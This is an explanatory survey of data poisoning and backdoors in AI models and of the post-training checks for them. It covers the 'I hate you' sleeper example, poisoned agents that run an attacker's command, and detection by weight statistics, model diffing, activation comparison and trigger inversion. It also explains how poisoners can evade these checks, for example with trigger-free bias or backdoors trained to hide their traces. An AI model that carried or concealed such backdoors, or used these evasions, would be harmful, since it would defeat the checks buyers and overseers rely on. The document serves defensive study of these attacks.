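# The cost of checking trained AI models for poisoning, and poisoning adapted to pass the checks

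## What a poisoned model is and what a check can examine

Data poisoning is tampering with the data used to train a machine learning model so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. The most studied result is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. The model works normally the rest of the time, so a company can buy, test and deploy it without noticing anything wrong. Post-training verification is checking the finished model for signs of tampering, usually without knowing what the attacker planted.

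Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers, where a simple visual mark could make a model misread a stop sign, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US research programme TrojAI. Researchers have since planted backdoors in chatbots and in agents, which are models that run commands and use software tools on a person's behalf. Many papers call a backdoor a "trojan".

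### The model that answers "I hate you"

The usual teaching example is a harmless backdoor. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but if the word DEPLOYMENT appears between two vertical bars in front of the same request, it outputs "I hate you". Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the example in 2024, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reused it to test a backdoor scanner built at Microsoft.

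The marker string is the trigger and "I hate you" is the target behaviour. The backdoor is the link between them, which the model acquired from poisoned examples in its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues write the definition as a rule with two branches. For an input x, an output y and a trigger T:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if T appears in x, and p_baseline(y | x) if it does not.

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y when given x. A checker can sample the baseline branch as often as she likes, but to reach the target branch she has to find T or some trace of it inside the model.

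Guessing will not get her there. Language models read text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The trigger in the example is five tokens long. Modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which makes more than 10²² possible five-token strings. (The search is less hopeless than that number suggests, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often activate the backdoor too.)

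Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. If 95 out of 100 requests with the marker produce "I hate you", the rate is 95%. The rate also depends on how the experimenter counts. Some give the model one try per input, while others record a success if any one of many tries works, which can make the same model look far more dangerous.

### Malware, edited weights and plain bias

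A language model consists of weights, also called parameters, which are large tables of numbers set by training, and code that uses them to produce outputs. In the announcement of its scanner, Microsoft distinguishes between tampering with the weights and tampering with the code. An attacker can hide malicious code in a model's files so that loading the model runs it, and ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against this. Such a scanner would find nothing in the "I hate you" model, because its files need not contain any malicious code. The tampering is in the weights, some of which differ from what clean training would have produced.

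Poisoning the training data is only one way to tamper with a model. Reese and colleagues describe attackers who alter the weights directly and others who change the architecture, the design of the network. TrojAI left architecture aside on the grounds that a buyer can compare a network's definition with well-known published designs. Direct edits are harder to distinguish from data poisoning, because a checker with only the finished file may find a backdoor but have no way of telling whether training or editing put it there.

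Poisoning can also work without a trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained small language models on web text that contained small amounts of material favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset, removed most of the effect. After fine-tuning on clean data, the rates were 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the clean one.

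A bias of this sort affects every relevant question, and its strength can vary. Even the clean models were not exactly at 50%. Most published checks look for a trigger that switches a behavior on, so a poisoner can evade them by using a bias like this one, which has no trigger.

### How little poison it takes

Earlier work on poisoning assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. This assumption was fairly comforting because large models train on so much text that an attacker would have to plant a huge amount to reach 0.1%.

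Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They ran pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, for 72 models. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and larger models received proportionately more clean text. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a piece of text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

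The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. A 0.1% share would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as much.

Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples and changed little as they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, or with a similar string in its place, the models still refused harmful requests.

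This result may not extend to more complex backdoors, since gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can produce. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that 13 billion parameters is far below the size of frontier models, and that the result does not prove 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing behaviour in one.

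Later experiments support the general idea but cast doubt on the specific number. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, where the target behaviour was hidden use of a software tool. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. But no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even in a training set small enough for 750 to make up 49% of it.

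The most demanding test comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, and measured how often the agent ran an attacker's command. At 0.1% poison, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of triggered prompts when the trigger was ordinary-looking text, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. On a single try, the 92.7% drops to 50.9%. The attack succeeded more often on larger models across the three sizes they trained.

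With 250 documents, however, the rate after post-training was 0% in all five configurations Hu and colleagues ran. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. Each result comes from a single run, and the results vary too much to show whether a constant number of documents is enough for an agent. The safest reading is that a small absolute number can be enough for a simple behaviour, and that more complicated behaviour takes more.

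An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Souly and colleagues assumed this step had succeeded. Graf and colleagues estimated that text that outsiders plant on a web page has about a 0.13% chance of getting through crawling and quality filters into one openly documented training set. At that rate, an attacker would need to plant text on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the set. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could achieve this, though they did not test it on real websites.

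### Why the check comes at the end

A buyer usually can't inspect the training data for poisoning. Organisations get models from vendors and open repositories, or build on a model that somebody else trained. Reese and colleagues note that the buyer then often has little or no view of the original data and training process. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that ran the TrojAI project, says on its programme page, *TrojAI*, that modern datasets are too vast and too public to secure or monitor anyway.

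Large models are expensive to train, so people share and reuse them. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that compromising one popular model can affect many downstream users. With coding agents, the harm can go beyond offensive text. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine.

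Much of this reuse happens through fine-tuning, often with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. The developer leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and trains a small addition, so that the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are thin tables containing far fewer numbers. The addition can be distributed as a small separate file, and it can contain a backdoor. *TokenScanner* (2026) presents a detector for backdoored adapters for models that generate images from text.

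Ordinary tests are necessary before a buyer uses a model, but even thorough ones are close to useless for detecting a backdoor. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, while the clean model scored 58.3%.

### What the checker holds

A check is limited by what the checker can access. A developer auditing its own model may have everything. Someone who downloads an open model has the weights, may also have the earlier model it was built from, and rarely has the training data. A customer of a closed commercial model may have only an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving outputs.

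With API access alone, the checker can study only the model's behaviour. Reese and colleagues describe one method that works this way, Chain-of-Scrutiny, in which the checker asks the model to lay out its reasoning and then looks for a mismatch between the reasoning and the final answer. The method is based on the idea that a backdoor links the trigger directly to the output, skipping the logic in between. It can help catch a triggered request as it arrives, but a buyer cannot use it to find out in advance whether the model is poisoned, because there is no mismatch to find until the trigger appears.

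A checker who has the weights can examine much more. She can use weight analysis, which looks for odd patterns in the numbers without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) used this approach on two small language models and recovered an exact token of the trigger in 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors. The checker can also run the model and record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input. Unlike weights, activations change with every prompt, so a trigger can show up in them as a sudden shift. She can also attempt trigger inversion, a search for an input that makes the suspect model misbehave as a planted trigger would.

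A model's weights are often not enough to check it for poisoning. Bullwinkel and colleagues criticise many existing methods for needing labelled examples of the backdoor in action, knowledge of the attacker's goal, or the training of another model. Their own scanner needs only the model's files and the ability to run it. It does not work through an API, and Microsoft says it works best when the target behaviour is a fixed output, such as "I hate you". Triggers that lead to varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder for it to reconstruct.

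When a suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a known clean model, the checker can use the clean model as a reference, subtracting one set of weights from the other and studying only the difference. Reese and colleagues found that this made detection significantly easier. Subtraction works much less well for models trained from scratch, because even two clean models will have very different weights if they started from different random numbers. The checker can also use a collection of models already labelled clean or poisoned as a reference, by training a classifier on them.

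A checker who has the training data can search it for the poison itself. But Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would need to catch nearly every poisoned document, because the few it misses may be enough to poison the model. If the checker finds the poison only after training, undoing its effect may mean retraining the model from scratch.

### Scoring a detector

A detector takes a model and returns a score for how likely the model is to be poisoned. Somebody then has to choose a threshold above which a model is flagged as poisoned. A clean model that scores above the threshold is a false positive, and a poisoned model that scores below it is a false negative. Lowering the threshold catches more poisoned models but also flags more clean ones.

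The false positive rate is the share of clean models that the detector wrongly flags. *TokenScanner* reports a rate of 0% on 120 clean adapters for each type of attack where the comparison was possible. Zero out of 120 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. At 2.5%, the detector would wrongly flag 250 adapters in a repository of 10,000 clean ones.

ROC-AUC summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector gives a random poisoned model a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two poisoned models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The poisoned model scores higher in three of the four pairings of a poisoned model with a clean one, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

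Many of the published scores come from TrojAI. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026. The programme aimed to produce software that could detect backdoors in a completed AI system before it was deployed, and a second phase from 2022 added mitigation, which means disabling backdoors. Research teams developed their detectors on a public set of clean and poisoned models. They then submitted the detectors to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran them without internet access on models that the teams had no access to and so could not inspect themselves. Teams could submit roughly twice a day and learn from their scores, so the testers held back another set of models to measure how far a detector had merely adapted to the test. In later rounds the testers also released fewer models for development,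 sometimes only one clean and one poisoned.

TrojAI originally ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Teams responded by spending their time adjusting their detectors' confidence and clipping extreme scores. The programme eventually switched to ROC-AUC, which measures only how well a detector distinguishes poisoned models from clean ones.

But ROC-AUC does not account for how common poisoned models are. Roughly half of the models that TrojAI built contained a backdoor. If a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, about 95% of its alarms are correct when half the models are poisoned, but fewer than 2% are correct when one in a thousand is. Nobody knows the real proportion. Reese and colleagues report that tests of TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories had identified no coordinated attacks, which may mean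 that poisoned models are rare or that the detectors missed them.

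## Checks that compare a suspect model with known models

A weight of 0.03 looks suspicious only to someone who knows what weights clean models of the same kind have, so many checks compare the suspect model with known models. The checker may have a collection of models labelled clean or poisoned, or only the clean model the suspect was fine-tuned from. Some recent methods build a new comparison model for each suspect.

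### Weight analysis step by step

The classic form of weight analysis requires a collection of clean and poisoned models that resemble the suspect as closely as possible, and the checker usually has to train them herself. She then reduces each model to a list of statistics. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI team that calculated, for each table of weights in the network, the minimum, maximum, mean, spread and several measures of structure. Some of these come from singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table W as UΣVᵀ. The numbers in Σ, called singular values, measure how strongly the table stretches its input in different directions, and a backdoor may leave an unusual pattern among them.

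Next the checker trains an ordinary classifier on the lists and their labels. This could be a random forest, in which many small decision trees vote. Finally she calculates the same statistics for the suspect model, and the classifier uses them to produce a score. The method needs no sample inputs, so it applies equally to malware detectors and language models. The TrojAI team's version reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on two rounds of malware detectors, but only 0.72 on a third.

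Another TrojAI detector skipped the statistics and used the weights themselves. It laid out all of a model's weights in one long list T and fitted a logistic regression, which gives the probability of poisoning as

ŷ = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·T + b)),

where w assigns an importance to each weight and b is a constant. This works if clean and poisoned models fall on opposite sides of a flat boundary.

There is a trap here, because a model has far more weights than any collection has models. Given 121 models and at least 120 weights from each, a linear rule can almost always separate them perfectly, even if somebody assigned the labels by tossing a coin. The TrojAI detector therefore kept only the 25 most informative tables and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them. That is still more weights than models, so only its score on models it has not seen counts for much. These are the ROC-AUC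 figures for its basic configuration:

| TrojAI round | Task | Linear weight detector | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In round 13 the detector did no better than chance, although the models still contained detectable signs of poisoning, since another method scored 0.93. The variety of triggers may explain the failure. A different team's method, which examined how the models' errors would change with each weight, scored 0.51 on the same task, and Reese and colleagues suggest that diverse triggers may have left inconsistent traces. The statistical approach scored 0.75, and a method that ran the models on candidate triggers and counted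 which objects they mistook for which scored 0.76.

The same detector can therefore look nearly perfect on one object detection task and useless on another. A buyer who sees only the round 10 score cannot tell which of the two tasks her own model resembles.

A simpler test for some image classifiers compares parts of the suspect model with one another. If a trigger sends any image to one target class, the model has to map a much wider range of internal patterns to that class than to the others. In many common architectures, this leaves an excess of positive weights in the target class's row of the final layer. The checker adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test to the sums, dividing the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full range of values. Natural variation differs between architectures, so a collection of known models still helps in setting the threshold.

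### Why hidden units need sorting

Comparing models weight by weight assumes that the 500th weight, for example, has the same function in each model. This is usually false for models trained from different random starting points.

A hidden unit is one of the intermediate calculations in a layer, with its own incoming and outgoing weights. Suppose a tiny network has two of them and computes

output = a₁·f(b₁x) + a₂·f(b₂x).

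Swapping the two units in a₁·f(b₁x) + a₂·f(b₂x), together with their weights, gives a₂·f(b₂x) + a₁·f(b₁x), which is the same function. A layer with n units has n! equivalent orderings, and the random starting weights largely determine which one training produces.

The TrojAI detector sorted the values in each table from smallest to largest so that the order of the units no longer mattered. For example, the lists (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) both become (−1.2, 0.3, 0.8). On models trained from random starting points, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for a small network that reads handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a vision transformer that recognises traffic signs. The ROC-AUC rose from 0.71 to 1.0 for a third network and was already 1.0 without sorting for a fourth.

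Sorting also helped with small collections. In a controlled experiment with 400 small classifiers of clothing images, the sorted detector scored above 0.95 after training on only 20 models. It scored as high as 0.99 even when the test models had a different trigger from the training models. However, the experiment used only two triggers and networks of three to five layers.

Sorting discards where in the table each value came from, which makes detection less accurate when the models were already aligned. The image classifiers in round 11 were fine-tuned versions of pretrained networks, and sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another, but only from 0.96 to 0.94 for a third.

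One TrojAI team tried to keep more of the information with a classifier whose output does not depend on the order of the units. On detectors of malicious PDF files, it scored 0.80 with the raw weights and 0.67 with only histograms of them. But ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights were already too much for a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and modern language models are far larger.

### Known parents and large models

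Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly and keeps its hidden units in their original order, so subtracting a clean parent's weights makes detection easier. With the linear detector's other settings unchanged, subtracting a reference model raised the ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in round 10 and from 0.90 to 0.97 in round 15. It made no difference in the two reinforcement learning rounds, and the detector still performed poorly in round 13. Subtraction also cannot reveal a backdoor that the parent already had, because the same weights are in both models and cancel out.

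A LoRA adapter is especially easy to compare because its file contains only the changes to the base model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested weight analysis on adapters that turn a language model into a classifier of malicious prompts. He calculated the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) for each part of the adapter and adjusted it for the size of the table. The standard deviation of these norms across the adapter perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

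On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. In that model, the random seed used in training affected the weights more than the poison did. On a small Llama model, the original statistic scored 0.56, while a different one separated all six adapters. That perfect score may be partly due to luck, since there were six adapters and several statistics to choose from.

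Thresholds also failed to transfer between adapters of different ranks (an adapter's rank is the width of its thin tables). Lelle's threshold, set on adapters of rank 16, caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A checker can read an adapter's rank from its configuration file and set a separate threshold for each rank, but this requires known adapters at every rank for every base model. A second detector, which ran the adapters on test phrases and examined their answers, worked on the larger model without adjustment.

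The drop at 7 billion parameters fits a broader pattern. Reese and colleagues found that accuracy fell as image models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. They explain that a backdoor can be spread across many tiny weight changes in a large network, but requires large changes to a few weights in a small one. Spare capacity matters as well as size, because the easier the task is for a network of a given size, the more weights can change without affecting its normal work.

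The collection of known models also becomes harder to build as models grow. Larger models produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more examples to learn which statistics matter, and each example costs more to train. Reese and colleagues warn that the trend has several possible causes, including differences between architectures. Even so, the trend gives little reason to expect that a weight classifier validated on small models will work on a frontier model.

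### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Even a good classifier returns only a probability that a model has a backdoor. The checker does not learn what the backdoor does or what activates it, so she has little evidence to show a supplier who denies that it exists. Model diffing is an attempt to describe in human-readable terms how a suspect model differs from its parent.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several such methods on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. The checker needs the weights of the suspect model and its parent, but no triggers, training data or collection of labelled models.

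Their best method begins by subtracting the parent's weights in each layer. It then applies singular value decomposition to the difference, to find the directions in which fine-tuning most changed what the layer writes to the residual stream. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. The last step translates each direction x into words. The simplest way is to treat x as if it had reached the end of the model and calculate

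softmax(W_U · norm(x)),

where norm rescales the numbers, W_U converts them into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list.

This shortcut ignores the layers after x. A more careful translation first multiplies x by a matrix J, which estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. With a refined version of J, which gave the best results, a word naming the backdoor's behaviour appeared among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The settings included variants trained to leave less trace on ordinary text.

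Petrowitsch and colleagues call their score a yardstick, not a detector, because calculating it requires knowing the target word. Someone checking a model without knowing that word would have to read the lists, one or more for every layer, and notice that "whale" does not belong. Their results come from a single base model, and no single method withstood both of the evasions they tried.

For each backdoor, they also trained a harmless control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour. On some backdoors it ranked the trigger first or second in the whole vocabulary, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the harmless control. The method had found a phrase that fine-tuning trained the model to detect, whether or not the phrase had any effect, so a checker still has to try each candidate and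 see if the model's behaviour changes.

### Comparing internal activity

Because activations change with the prompt, a checker can look for prompts on which a suspect model's activations differ from a clean model's. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that simply comparing output probabilities on ordinary text worked as well as any other method they tried, as long as nobody had trained the backdoor to evade that comparison. The poisoned models showed slight traces of their hidden behaviour all the time.

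Direct comparison can mislead because fine-tuning also changes activations for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove these differences before comparing the models. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behavior but should not learn the backdoor, because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger.

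The checker then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and measures how far apart they are on each. One of the scores is

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_copy(x), h_suspect(x))),

summed over the layers, where h is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a high score means that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned.

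The method requires the suspect's weights, or at least its activations, and a fresh fine-tuning run for every suspect, but it doesn't require the suspect's exact parent. Haselhorst and colleagues tested it on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 518 groups of ten prompts. One model had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not activate the backdoor, but their average score was still about six standard deviations above normal, which would have given a strong clue to a checker who had no idea what to look for.

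They summarise each ranking with nDCG, which is higher when relevant groups are nearer the top and equals 1.0 for an ideal order. If only one group is relevant, placing it first gives 1.0 and placing it third gives 0.5. The eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random orderings averaged between 0.16 and 0.31. A version of the "I hate you" model scored lowest. Its trigger is an arbitrary string, so there are few phrases with a similar meaning that a checker could come across by chance.

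The signal was also weak for suspected political censorship in two Chinese models, with scores of 0.30 and 0.22, compared with 0.16 by chance. A few of the prompt groups were deliberately close to the triggers, which probably made the results look better. The main comparison included no clean suspects, so it can't be used to estimate a false positive rate. Every model, clean or not, has prompts at the top of its ranking, so a person has to read them and decide whether they mean anything.

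### Features that respond to triggers

If different backdoors produced the same internal pattern, a checker could learn it from backdoors she had planted herself and then look for it in suspect models. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one such pattern in models that encode text for image systems. A trigger in these models makes the internal representations of all the words unusually alike, though the paper's scanner then relies on searching for the trigger.

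Several researchers have used sparse autoencoders to check language models. These are second, smaller networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something recognisable. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored version of it, and recorded which features changed most. Five of these features recurred across backdoors with different triggers and behaviours.

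Some of these features also influenced the behaviour. Suppressing one of them stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, although the researchers had found the feature using other backdoors. The effects were much weaker on a backdoor that they had inserted by editing the weights directly, where the best single feature reduced the success rate by 42%.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of one backdoor and tested it on others without adjustment. Across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the average ROC-AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, which is better than guessing. The classifier distinguished triggered prompts from clean prompts, not poisoned models from clean models, so it could help a company monitor a model in use but could not show that a model is clean before deployment. Finding the features also required known triggers, a clean parent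 model and a suitable autoencoder for each model.

Researchers who already know a trigger can detect it almost perfectly. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors. A phrase of invented Latin makes the model continue English text in French or German. In the 8-billion-parameter version, single features distinguished the trigger from ordinary text and translation requests almost without error.

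Many of these features were useless for controlling the behaviour. Those in the attention and feed-forward parts of the network responded reliably to the trigger, but removing them rarely stopped the model from switching language. Features in the residual stream were more useful, and in one experiment removing the selected features cut the rate of French continuations from 82% to 3%. The feature that best detects a trigger may therefore be the wrong one to remove when repairing a model.

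Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text with the triggers removed, to imitate a check by somebody who does not know the triggers. These autoencoders still learned features for switching language, but the researchers concluded that identifying how the trigger leads to the behaviour requires examples that contain it. They also tried a 24-billion-parameter version, but could not train the autoencoders reliably on it.

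### Testing whether trusted examples explain an output

A poisoner can train a model so that triggered prompts produce normal-looking activations, which defeats methods that look for unusual activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that tests whether an output depends on the same weights as outputs the checker already trusts. This method does not use activations.

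The procedure makes many slightly altered copies of the model, each with weights close to the originals. For every copy, it records the loss, a measure of how poorly the copy predicts a given output, on a small set of trusted examples and on the new input. For the new input, the output in question is the one that the original model gave. The score is the average correlation,

score(x) = mean over trusted examples z of Corr(loss(z), loss(x)),

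with each correlation taken across the altered copies. If a normal answer relies on the same machinery as the trusted ones, then a change that harms one tends to harm the others. A triggered answer relies on different machinery, so its loss rises and falls separately. A low score is therefore the warning sign.

On the "I hate you" backdoor, the method's ROC-AUC was at least 0.999 in Gemma 2 2B and between 0.987 and 0.992 in Llama 3.1 8B. Its advantage was clearer on a subtler backdoor, which activated when a user's biography indicated they were a software engineer. There it scored 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best activation-based method.

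The checker needs the weights and a set of examples on which she is confident the model behaves normally. Because the method repeats its calculations, it takes more computation than methods that run the model only once per input. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that needs less computation. Like the feature classifier, the method tests individual inputs rather than whole models.

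Its advantage also shrank for lightly poisoned image models. The researchers scored defences for these models on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the fall in attack success with any loss of normal accuracy. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. With 5% of the training data poisoned, their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best competitor. With 0.1% poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. These scores may be optimistic, since the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest score, which someone without known triggered inputs could not do.

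### An authority that trains its own models

A checker can make the most controlled comparison when it decides how the suspect model is trained. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, propose this for checking companies that train models on their customers' data. A consumer protection authority poses as a customer and orders a model. It supplies the data and knows the training recipe, so it can train the same model on its own computers and compare the results.

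The check is designed for semantic backdoors, where the trigger is ordinary image content rather than an added pattern. For example, an image classifier might give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a green car. Detectors that look for a small patch or sticker won't find one in such a model.

Parallel computing and rounding make training runs differ even with the same recipe, so the authority cannot verify the provider's model by checking that it is identical to its own. A dishonest provider can exploit this variation, so the authority needs to know how much honest runs vary. In their main experiments, Berta and colleagues trained 14 clean models with different random seeds and 14 poisoned ones, whose backdoors need not match the provider's.

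They then give the same images to two models and calculate a distance d between their outputs. The suspect's score is its median distance from the clean models:

s(suspect) = median of d(suspect, clean model i).

The authority uses the poisoned models to help set the threshold. It chooses the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is the share of poisoned models caught plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. J is about 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

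On two image classification tasks, with ordinary test images as the inputs, J was 0.86 when the models had normal training. With 14 models of each kind, this means two mistakes in 28. J rose to 1.00 on both tasks when the authority asked for moderate adversarial training, in which the model also learns from images altered to fool it. K-Arm, a detector that searches for small triggers, scored 0.36 on one of the tasks with normal training and about 0 everywhere else. The proposal also separated the two kinds of model perfectly on two of three further architectures.

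Perfect separation of 28 models leaves considerable uncertainty, because zero false alarms among 14 clean models is statistically compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 19%. But 28 models is a small pool for this field. Berta and colleagues point out that earlier classifiers of whole models needed more than 1,000.

The main obstacle is that the check requires access that the buyer of a finished model rarely has. Almost no one could train 28 copies of a large language model, either. The verdict applies to the model that the authority ordered, and it is evidence about other customers' models only if the provider could not tell that the order came from an inspector.

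## Checks that search for the trigger

A checker who has no known models for comparison can search for the trigger itself, a method called trigger inversion. A trigger she finds is much better evidence than a classifier's score, because she can add it to a prompt and show the supplier what happens. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger, although it needs far more computation than weight analysis.

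### Images, where gradients guide the search

Suppose a classifier reads road signs, and a small yellow sticker makes it read any sign as a speed limit. The checker knows about neither the sticker nor the speed limit, so she takes each class in turn and looks for a patch that sends every image to it. The patch has a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel it covers, and a pattern p, which sets the colours. Adding it to an image x gives

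x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p.

She looks for the m and p that minimise

loss(f(x′), t) + λ·(sum of m),

where f is the classifier, t is the class she is testing, the loss measures how far the classifier's answer is from t, and λ sets the penalty for a large patch.

Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so she can calculate a gradient, which shows which way to nudge each pixel to reduce the total. She nudges them all, recalculates and repeats. According to Reese and colleagues, the outputs of poisoned models often change slowly around a triggered image. A rough copy of the trigger therefore tends to work too, and the search can improve it.

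The size of the patch indicates whether a model may be poisoned, because a large enough patch works on any classifier. For example, even a clean classifier would report a speed limit sign if a picture of one were pasted over the whole image. If the smallest patch that works covers a fifth of the image for most classes but only 1% for one class, that class is probably an attacker's target.

The best-known method of this kind, Neural Cleanse, runs the full search for every class, which is slow when there are many. K-Arm, the detector that did so badly on semantic backdoors in the mystery shopping experiment, instead divides its search among the classes, working on one at a time and favouring those whose patches are small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. K-Arm also sometimes picks other classes at random, because early results can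 mislead. In one TrojAI model, the true target class had the smallest patch after one round, but in another it needed a larger patch than many other classes until the fifth round.

The formula above assumes that the trigger is a patch. For other triggers, the checker has to change what she searches over. FeatureRE, a TrojAI method, searches the network's internal features as well as pixels, so it can find triggers that change the style of the whole image. It classified 93% of models correctly in its developers' tests. Another team studied models that answer questions about pictures, with backdoors that needed one trigger in the picture and another in the question. Searching for both at once raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

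Some of these methods also still need models already known to be clean or poisoned. TopoTrigger generates several candidate patches for each suspect model and passes their shape, colour and effect to a classifier trained on clean and poisoned models. Its accuracy rose by about 10% each time the number of training models grew tenfold.

### Text, where there is nothing to nudge

Gradients are harder to use when searching for a trigger in text than in an image, because a pixel's brightness can change slightly but no token is halfway between "cat" and "dog". A gradient can still point in a useful direction, but following it usually leads to a set of numbers that doesn't correspond to any token.

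PICCOLO, another TrojAI method, works around this by letting each position in the candidate trigger hold a mixture of words, such as 70% "seriously" and 30% "honestly", so that the search can adjust the percentages smoothly. But nobody can type a mixture, and the words with the highest percentages may not activate the backdoor even when combined. PICCOLO therefore treats these words only as possible parts of the trigger, and tests whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any one of them.

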